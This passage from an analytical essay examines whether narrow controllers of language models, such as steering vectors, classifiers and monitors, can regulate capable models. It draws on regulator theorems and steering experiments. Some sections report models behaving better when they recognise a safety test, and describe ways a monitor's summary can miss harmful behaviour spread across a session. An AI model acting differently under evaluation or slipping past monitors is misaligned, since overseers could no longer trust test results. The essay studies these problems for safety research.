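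In Ashby's terms, the vector is the disturbance and the model is the regulator. The model can respond to what it has written so far, while the vector is the same at every token. A controller that measured the activations could steer more strongly after a restart, so more variety might help here too. For now the effect is small, since more than 96% of the answers showed no successful recovery of this kind. The comparison between models is also weak evidence about the effect of model size, because the one model that stands out also differs from most of the others in design and training.

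*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a 2026 forum post, argues that steering works only if the push is the right size. The model recovers from a push that is too weak and becomes incoherent if the push is too strong. The post calls the range in between the viable steering window and predicts that it will close as models improve.

The experiment used Google's Gemma 3 models and the question "What type of bird is a caracara?" A caracara is a falcon, and the aim was to make the models answer "owl". The steering vector was the difference between the activations at "owl" and at "hawk" in a single sentence. Five short programming problems tested general ability. The window shrank as the models grew, and the largest models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. The three smaller models showed the same trend on two other questions, about a capital city and a planet.

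In the replies, one commenter compares the method to "14th-century surgery" and suggests that larger models may just need better vectors. Another recommends steering at more layers and asking more varied questions. This commenter had also tested a different method, which works on the model's weights, on Gemma 3 models up to 12 billion parameters and found no clear limit. The author agrees that a false fact is probably an unusually hard target, because larger models may store well-known facts redundantly across many layers, but still worries about the trend across model sizes, which the difficulty of the task doesn't explain.

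A steering vector made from one pair of words is certainly a poor one, because it contains every difference between "owl" and "hawk", including many that have nothing to do with caracaras, and there are no other pairs to average them out. Other experiments don't show a clear decline in steering's effect as models grow. Auto Steer changed the style of the 70-billion-parameter Llama about as much as it changed the style of the 8-billion-parameter one, and did less damage. In the test by Wu and colleagues, the difference of means worked about equally well on both Gemma models, while prompting worked much better on the larger one. So steering may fall further behind prompting as models grow, even if it doesn't stop working.

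### How to tell the causes apart

A single experiment could separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time on the same model and concepts:

| Change | If the controller has too little variety | If something else is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Train a better vector and keep it fixed | Little improvement | Large improvement, if the old vector was poor |
| Remove the vector's overlap with other features | Side effects remain | Side effects shrink, if features were entangled |
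| Reduce the strength | The behaviour fades as fast as the damage | The damage fades faster, if the push was too strong |
| Let the activations decide when or how hard to steer | Better than choosing at random | No better than choosing at random |

The last test needs to be compared with the random version, using the same vector and the same total amount of steering. Otherwise, an improvement might come from steering less. In the study of token timing described earlier, which made this comparison, informed choices reduced toxicity about twice as much as random ones. Variety mattered there, but the study used the same vector throughout, so it doesn't show whether a better vector would have made those choices unnecessary.

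Steering in both directions would help to separate entanglement from excess strength. Suppose that adding a vector lowers accuracy by 5 points and subtracting it lowers accuracy by 1. The average, 3 points, is the damage done by a push of that size in either direction. The other 2 points add to the damage when the vector is added and reduce it when the vector is subtracted, as one would expect if the vector overlapped with a feature that matters for accuracy. Yang and colleagues saw such a reversal at low strengths, where some vectors slightly improved unrelated abilities and the opposite vectors removed or reversed the gain.

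To test the claim about capable models, researchers would have to repeat these experiments on models of increasing size, with the best vector they could train for each. If the argument from variety is right, the number of settings a controller needs will rise with capability. None of the steering experiments described here measured that number. They show that better vectors can bring large improvements even when they are still fixed, so the failure of a crude vector is little evidence of what narrow channels can do.

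### States that no prompt can produce

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steering almost always puts a model into an internal state that no prompt could produce. A model has a fixed vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Each prompt produces one list of activations at a given position, and these lists are isolated points in a continuous space. Steering moves the activations away from one of these points, and they would match a real prompt only if they landed exactly on another.

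The proof uses the squared distance between a steered state and the state that some other prompt produces. This distance is a real-analytic (very smooth) function of the model's parameters, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of probability zero. Mishra and colleagues rule out the first case by finding parameters for which the distance isn't zero. Their result covers vectors made from average differences, and they also show that even a vector designed to produce a match at one token will almost surely not produce one at the next.

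Adding a random number as small as 0.000001 to each activation would also produce a state that no prompt matches exactly, but would probably not change the text. Mishra and colleagues therefore searched for prompts that produced activations close to the steered ones in three models, and found that every candidate's activations were still far from them. This is stronger evidence of a practical difference, although a search can't cover all prompts.

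They also write that no prompt produces the steered behaviour, but this doesn't follow if "behaviour" means the text the model writes. A language model's last step maps many different activations to the same output, so a steered model and a prompted one can write the same sentence from different internal states.

The result matters most for claims about safety. If researchers subtract a refusal vector and the model then explains how to make a weapon, they have shown what someone with access to the model's internals can do, but not that any user could get the same answer with a prompt. Likewise, a model that becomes incoherent under strong steering may do so only because steering has put it in a state that never occurs in normal use.

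A single fixed steering vector can put a model into states that no prompt can produce, even though users can send an astronomical number of different prompts. This complicates the idea of a narrow channel, because the number of possible inputs doesn't determine which states they can reach.

### Steering as a tool for safety tests

Developers also steer models to test them. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better during the test than in ordinary use, so a good result is weak evidence that the model is safe. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* reports that Apollo Research, which evaluates models for developers, could not rule this out for Claude Opus 4.6. One remedy is to find a vector for awareness of being tested, subtract it from the model's activations and run the test again.

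According to Mishra and colleagues, Anthropic used activation steering to suppress Claude 4.5's awareness of being tested. The model gave almost no unsafe responses in standard tests but gave more when steered this way, and in one trial with a particular vector 8% of its behaviour was misaligned. The model may behave worse when nothing suggests it is being tested. But vectors for other behaviours can weaken safeguards as a side effect, so the 8% could also reflect damage from the steering.

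Random vectors of the same strength help separate the two explanations. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes such a control on Llama-3.1-8B. Steering at three layers along the direction that separates tests from real use made the model worse at distinguishing them, with a modest loss of accuracy. The steering affected three separate tasks, and matched random vectors reproduced none of these effects. A stricter control, like Raj's, would use vectors that disrupt unrelated output as much as the steering vector does.

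Steering can also have little effect. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that suppressing a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model's awareness of being tested barely changed its measured self-preservation. Increasing that awareness lowered self-preservation from 56.7% to 39.9%. Only 0.8% of the model's unsteered responses contained words that suggest awareness of testing, so there may have been little to suppress.

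Even when steering suppresses a model's awareness that it is being evaluated, the result can be hard to interpret. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) separates reasoning in which a model suspects a test of its abilities from reasoning in which it suspects a test of its safety. The two kinds of suspicion had opposite relationships with refusal, and steering changed them by different amounts. Two interventions that each halve overall awareness could therefore affect the model's behavior differently.

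Testers also can't assume that a model is unable to tell when they are steering it. In *Steering Awareness* (2025), researchers trained seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to report when a steering vector was active. The best model detected up to 95.5% of vectors for concepts it hadn't been trained on, with no false alarms on the unsteered controls. The training didn't help the models resist steering, and on a test of factual questions it made them easier to steer, by 4 to 25 percentage points.

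## Must a good regulator be a model of what it regulates?

Premise 4 holds that a good regulator must be a model of the system it regulates. It goes back to *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970).

Before Conant and Ashby published their theorem, people who designed complex regulators, for instance for airport traffic, often began by building a model, but nobody had shown that they needed one. Brain researchers had suggested only that the brain might work by modelling its surroundings. Conant and Ashby believed their theorem proved that a model was necessary in both cases.

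### What Conant and Ashby proved

In the theorem, a system's state, S, and the regulator's action, R, together determine the outcome, Z. This is Ashby's table game with a fixed probability for each row. A regulator is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

Conant and Ashby first define good regulation as keeping outcomes within a set of good events, such as the shots that hit a pheasant. For their theorem, they instead call a regulator optimal if no other rule gives the outcomes lower entropy. The theorem states that the simplest optimal regulator responds to each state of the system with one definite action, which they write as a mapping h: S → R.

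A greenhouse with three kinds of weather and three possible actions illustrates the proof:

| Weather | Heat | Do nothing | Open the vents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | right | too cold | too cold |
| Mild | too hot | right | right |
| Hot | too hot | too hot | right |

Suppose the three kinds of weather are equally likely. A regulator heats the greenhouse in cold weather and opens the vents in hot weather. In mild weather it tosses a coin to decide between heating and doing nothing. The greenhouse is at the right temperature five times in six and too hot otherwise, so the outcome has an entropy of 0.65 bits.

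The main step of the proof is a lemma that all the actions an optimal regulator uses in a given state lead to the same outcome. Suppose a regulator sometimes uses two actions in one state, and they lead to different outcomes. If it used the action with the more common outcome slightly more often, that outcome would become even more common and the other rarer, which always lowers entropy. (If both outcomes are equally common, a shift in either direction lowers it.) The regulator therefore wasn't optimal. In the greenhouse, "right" is more common than "too hot", so the regulator should stop heating in mild weather. The entropy then falls to zero.

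The last step removes needless randomness. In mild weather, doing nothing and opening the vents both give the right temperature, so a regulator could toss a coin between them and still be optimal. Always choosing the same one would give the same outcomes. Doing this for every state produces a regulator with one action per state, which is what Conant and Ashby mean by "simplest".

The proof would be even shorter if success meant staying inside an acceptable set. A regulator that succeeds in every state could keep one successful action for each state and drop the others. Conant and Ashby instead measure success by entropy, so a greenhouse that is always scorching counts as perfectly regulated, just like the water bath stuck at 45°C.

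### How little "model" means here

Conant and Ashby struggle to define "model". Their examples include a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, a model of Switzerland with exaggerated heights, and a subway map on which only the connections are accurate. They find no natural boundary between models and other things, and they admit that adjusting the definitions could make "practically any assertion one likes" true. They settle on counting a regulator as a model if its actions are "merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping".

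Such a mapping can assign the same action to different states. The greenhouse has two simplest optimal regulators. One does nothing in mild weather, so each kind of weather gets a different action. The other opens the vents in both mild and hot weather, so nobody could tell from the open vents whether the weather was mild or hot. Both are models by this definition. The paper's abstract calls the regulator "isomorphic" to the system, but mathematicians normally reserve that word for one-to-one correspondences.

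Conant and Ashby don't discuss language models, so applying their theorem to them is an inference. A pass-or-block classifier that always gives the same verdict on the same text is a mapping from texts to actions. It sorts 10^2,500 possible responses into two groups, which the definition allows, so having only two states doesn't disqualify it under the theorem. But being a mapping doesn't make a classifier a good regulator, since a filter that blocked every text with an even number of letters would also be a mapping.

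A fixed steering vector is an even simpler mapping, because it responds to every state with the same action. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) criticise the theorem for allowing the regulator's policy to be a constant function, and they don't accept a deterministic policy as meaningful evidence of a model. If a filter replaces every response with the same refusal, its outcomes have zero entropy and its rule could hardly be simpler. By Conant and Ashby's definition, the filter is therefore a model of the language model, although it never reads the model's text.

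Whether a more useful filter is optimal depends on how the outcome, Z, is defined. The earlier filter blocks exactly the ten harmful outputs among 1,000. If Z is the text the user receives, this filter's outcomes have 9.93 bits of entropy, and the filter that blocks everything does better. If Z records only whether each decision was right, the entropy is zero and this filter is optimal, but a filter that gets every decision wrong is also optimal.

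Conant and Ashby also concede that some optimal regulators aren't models. They dismiss these as "unnecessarily complex", because an optimal regulator can fail to be a model only by adding pointless randomness. This is awkward for premise 4, the claim that narrow controllers contain too little, because the theorem sets no minimum for what a controller must contain.

### Criticisms of the theorem and its title

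Many people still rely on the title. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) rejects an argument for machine consciousness based on the theorem but fully accepts that regulation requires internal models. Its example is a thermostat, which it describes as having a model of room temperature. Yampolskiy also takes the theorem to mean that control requires a model in roughly the everyday sense, as do Telukunta and colleagues.

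The title claims more than the proof supports, as Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. The proof covers only optimal regulators that aren't needlessly complex, not every good one. Virgo and colleagues credit blog posts by the mathematician John Baez (2016) and the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth (2021) with the same observation. Baez got stuck on the original paper because it used basic notation in unusual ways and didn't clearly state its hypotheses and conclusion. Wentworth objected that building a model usually means working out a system's variables and structure from evidence, which the theorem doesn't show regulators need to do.

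Another complaint is that the theorem's premises rarely hold. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) credits the paper with inspiring many researchers but argues that the theorem has little immediate use for neural networks, partly because its premises are "highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings". One such premise is that the regulator can match its action to the exact state of the system.

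Researchers in artificial life, who build simple creatures in software and robots, have also produced many apparent counterexamples: agents that do their tasks with no obvious model. Valentino Braitenberg's vehicles are a well-known case. In one design, each of two light sensors drives the wheel on the opposite side, so the wheel farther from a lamp turns faster and the vehicle steers towards the lamp. It has no map, no memory and no estimate of where the lamp is.

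Engineers have a similar objection about thermostats. A commenter on *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a forum post that extends the result, argues that a thermostat keeps a room at the chosen temperature "without modelling or learning anything", and that the theorem doesn't apply to it or to the rest of control theory. In the theorem's diagram, the regulator responds to the system's state, not to the outcome, whereas a thermostat measures the outcome. The post's author replies that the set-up is a toy model, not meant for building thermostats.

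Conant and Ashby had considered this kind of device, which they call error-controlled. They contrast it with cause-controlled regulation, in which the regulator responds to the disturbance directly. A cow regulates its blood temperature in both ways. One centre in its brain increases heat production only after the blood has cooled, while nerves in the skin detect cold air and trigger a response before the blood temperature falls. Conant and Ashby consider error control inferior because some error must occur before the regulator can act, but they maintain that the theorem covers both kinds.

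Controllers of language models differ in the same way. A classifier that reads the prompt can act before the model has written anything. One that reads the response as it appears has to wait for some harmful text, and a monitor that reviews an agent's completed actions may be too late to prevent damage. These differences in timing are a good reason to combine the controllers, whether or not any of them is a model of what it regulates.

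Control theory has its own version of the idea, the internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham published in 1976. People often summarise it as the claim that a feedback regulator must contain a dynamic model of its environment, but *The Internal Model Principle*, an explanation on the Alignment Forum, says every word of that sentence "needs a footnote". *Some remarks on regulator theorems no one asked for* recounts describing the principle to an engineering teacher at the University of Illinois, where Conant and Ashby had worked. The teacher didn't recognise it and called the result trivial.

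The required model can be very small, as the standard textbook case of the principle shows. If a controller has to cancel any steady disturbance exactly, without its designer knowing the system's precise properties, it needs a term that accumulates past errors. The PID controller that Nguyen and colleagues used for steering has such a term, and the accumulated total acts as a model of the constant disturbance to be cancelled, which is far less than a model of the whole language model.

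### Regulators that see only part of the system

Several people have tried to repair the theorem by dropping its unrealistic assumptions or using a stronger notion of a model. Wentworth began with a regulator that can't see the whole system, only an observation X that gives it some evidence about the state S. He showed that if the regulator maximises expected utility (the average value of the outcomes) and contains no needless randomness, its action depends only on P(S|X), the probabilities of the system's states given the observation. It must therefore treat two observations alike if they give every state the same probability.

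*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* proves the same result for regulators that minimise entropy. It allows noise at every stage and drops Conant and Ashby's simplifying assumption that all optimal regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes. In one of its examples, the system is a string of ten bits and the regulator has access to only the first five.

The proof uses the fact that a mixture of two different distributions has more entropy than the weighted average of their entropies. For instance, a greenhouse that is always at the right temperature and one that is always too hot both have zero entropy, but an even mixture of the two has one bit. Suppose that, after a certain observation, the regulator sometimes uses one action and sometimes another. The overall distribution of outcomes is then a mixture of the two distributions that would result from always using one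 action or the other after that observation. If those distributions differ, at least one of the fixed choices must give lower entropy than mixing.

The same reasoning applies when two observations carry the same evidence about the system. A regulator that responds to them differently is in effect mixing two actions after a single observation, so it either performs worse than it could or is needlessly complex.

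This version fits a classifier better than the original does, because a classifier often can't tell from the text whether the user means harm. Suppose that for each of two unrelated questions, one in fifty askers is an attacker. If all that matters is whether the user is an attacker, the simplest optimal filter gives both questions the same verdict. It behaves as if it calculated the probability of harm and acted on that number alone. An activation probe with a threshold works much like this, although no real probe's probabilities are exactly right.

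The best action may change if the probabilities do. If attackers learn that a question is useful and come to make up half of the people who ask it, a filter that was right to allow the question may now be wrong to allow it. Conant and Ashby also mention that the best mapping changes as the system's statistics change. A classifier may therefore need regular retraining even if nobody changes the model it guards.

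A fixed steering vector receives no observations while the model runs, so its only evidence is the probabilities its developer started with. By this theorem, the best it can do is apply the single push that works best on average under those probabilities, and it needs no model beyond them. A monitor is in the same position as a classifier, and its observation is a transcript or a set of activations.

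The post stresses that the theorem is also about a regulator's behaviour, not its internal structure. A regulator that behaves as if it calculated probabilities might instead look up each observation in a long list of observations and actions that somebody else prepared. The theorem is therefore not enough to support premise 4, which is about what a regulator contains.

### When stored information has to be a model

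Wentworth's stronger result, which others have nicknamed the "Gooder Regulator" theorem, does concern what a regulator contains. The regulator first receives some data about the system and stores a summary of them. It receives its task later, when it has only the summary to work from.

For example, a surveyor inspects ten features of a house, each equally likely to be sound or faulty. A buyer later asks one question, which the surveyor answers from notes. If the buyer is certain to ask about the roof, the notes need only one bit. If the buyer might ask about any of the ten features, the notes need ten bits, one for each feature. A surveyor who records no more than necessary will then describe all ten features but leave out anything the buyer won't ask about, such as the colour of the front door.

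The theorem has four conditions. The regulator must perform every task as well as its data allow. It must rely on a stored summary of the original data, because those data are gone when it acts. The possible tasks must vary enough that any two different conclusions about the system call for different actions in at least one task. The summary must contain as little information as possible. Under these conditions, the summary is equivalent to P(S|X), the probability of each state of the system given the original data. This is a model in a much more ordinary sense than Conant and Ashby's.

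A fixed steering vector stores no information about what the model is doing and receives no task, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. A trained classifier comes closer to fitting the theorem. Its training examples are the first round of data, its parameters are the summary, and each new text is a task. But real classifiers make mistakes and store more than they need, so they don't meet the first or last condition.

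Even a classifier that met all four conditions would have to model the difference between harmful and harmless text, not the language model itself. It only decides whether texts are harmful, so it would have to store whatever could change one of those decisions. A filter against chemical weapons would need a good deal of chemistry and some knowledge of how people disguise requests, but it wouldn't need to know how the guarded model would finish a sonnet.

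A monitor may face the same bottleneck during a long session if it keeps only a summary of what it has read. It can catch a bank card number and a PIN sent in separate messages only if the summary still records the first when the second arrives. If dozens of earlier events could each become dangerous in combination with a later one, the summary has to record all of them. A monitor that rereads the whole transcript each time doesn't need such a summary, but it uses more compute.

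### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

Virgo and colleagues' theorem still applies to every good regulator, but it changes what counts as having a model. They consider an agent coupled to an environment, both deterministic, and an observer who decides which combinations of their states are good. The agent is a good regulator if there is at least one set of good combinations that the pair never leaves once it has started there. This definition doesn't involve minimising entropy and is much closer to keeping outcomes within an acceptable set.

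A thermostat shows how the theorem works. The room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. The thermostat switches the heater on when the temperature reaches 19°C and off when it reaches 21°C. If the heater starts on at 19°C, the system repeats four combinations of heater state and temperature: on at 19°C, on at 20°C, off at 21°C and off at 20°C.

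An observer can use this list to attribute beliefs to the thermostat. When the heater is on, the thermostat "believes" that the room is at 19 or 20°C, and when it is off, that the room is at 20 or 21°C. These beliefs also change as a reasonable person's would. Someone who knows that the room is at 19 or 20°C and heats it can expect 20 or 21°C next. If the sensor then reads 21°C, the thermostat switches the heater off, and its new belief, 20 or 21°C, includes the true value. The new belief is less precise than the reading allows, but Virgo and colleagues permit an agent to forget details it doesn't need.

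They prove that if the pair never leaves a set of good combinations, an observer can interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment that it updates consistently, and according to which its goal is always met. The converse also holds. But the beliefs depend partly on the observer, who chose what to treat as the agent and its goal, so another observer might attribute different ones.

The theorem applies to every good regulator because it allows trivial models. Virgo and colleagues use the example of a doorstop, which has only one state. Under the theorem, an observer can credit the doorstop with an unchanging belief that everything is as it should be, though Virgo and colleagues doubt that anyone should take this interpretation seriously. A detective is at the other extreme, because a detective's beliefs change with every clue and success depends on those changes. Artificial-life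 agents often fall somewhere in between. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designers should always begin by building a model.

A fixed steering vector is like the doorstop. If it kept an AI model's behaviour acceptable indefinitely, it would count as having a model under the theorem, but a trivial one with a single unchanging belief. A classifier that judges each message separately carries no beliefs from one message to the next. A monitor that keeps a running suspicion score is more like the thermostat, because an observer can interpret each score as a belief about what the AI model may be doing.

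Two conditions limit how far the theorem applies to real controllers. First, the system must be deterministic. Language models usually choose tokens at random, although one could treat the program's random numbers as part of the environment's state. Second, the behaviour must never leave the good set, so a filter that misses one attack in a thousand counts as a regulator only from starting points that never lead to an attack it misses.

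### Agents that can pursue many goals

The strongest case for a link between competence and models comes from Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Their theorem covers agents that can achieve a wide range of goals on request. A goal may have several steps and may offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer to repair it. The theorem assumes that for every goal with up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. It also assumes that the agent is deterministic and that its environment has fixed rules and finitely many states, all visible to the agent and reachable from one another.

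An observer who knows only how such an agent responds to different goals can work out the environment's transition probabilities, which are the chances that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state. Richens and colleagues call a good estimate of these probabilities a world model.

To extract the agent's world model, the observer gives the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a hatch 30% of the time. The observer asks the agent to pull the lever 100 times and make one of two things true: the hatch opens at most k times, or it opens more than k times. The agent must commit to one alternative with its first action. If k is 10, a competent agent bets on more than 10, and if k is 50, it bets on at most 50. It changes its bet when k is near 30, so the observer can infer that the hatch opens about 30% of the time. The observer recovers the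 whole world model by repeating this for every state and action.

If P is the true probability, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With P at 0.5 and δ at 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for goals of 51 steps and 0.011 for goals of 5,001 steps. Agents that succeed at longer tasks must therefore have more accurate world models. Richens and colleagues tested this in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee didn't cover these agents, but their average error was still low and fell as the goals got longer, roughly in line with the formula.

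A second theorem gives the opposite result for short-sighted agents, which don't need a world model. If an agent is optimal only for goals that it must achieve at the next step, nobody can learn anything useful about the transition probabilities from its choices.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the original theorem's conditions. The agent may act at random, provided that δ is below one half, and it may see only part of its environment. The limit matters because an agent that settled every either-or goal with a coin toss would succeed at least half as often as the best agent, yet its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that a deterministic agent need only be competent at goals with two alternatives, which are far fewer than the goals the original theorem requires.

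Cifuentes points out that in the extension to partly hidden environments, goals refer to the environment's true states, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent may not need to know the underlying world at all. Similarly, a controller whose only goal is a low score from a toxicity classifier can succeed without any information about whether people would find the text toxic.

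None of the narrow controllers meets the conditions of these theorems. A steering vector doesn't accept goals or choose between actions. A classifier has one task and produces its output immediately, so it is closer to the short-sighted agents that need no world model. A monitor may follow an agent for hours, but its goal stays the same. Even the guardrails in *From Refusal to Recovery*, which correct an agent's actions over many steps, enforce only the safety specification they learned. A controller would come much closer to the conditions if it had to steer an AI agent through long tasks toward any goal people named. It would then probably need a detailed model of the agent and its surroundings.

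The capable agent under supervision is a better candidate, because it handles long tasks of many kinds. Richens and colleagues see this as useful for safety, because many proposals for supervising AI need an accurate model of the world in which the AI acts, and people may be unable to build one themselves. If a capable agent's choices already encode such a model, supervisors could extract it from the agent, much as an activation probe uses calculations that the guarded model has already done. However, supervisors could know what an agent has learned about its environment without knowing what it will do. The extraction method has also been shown to work in an environment with 20 states, which is far simpler than the internet.
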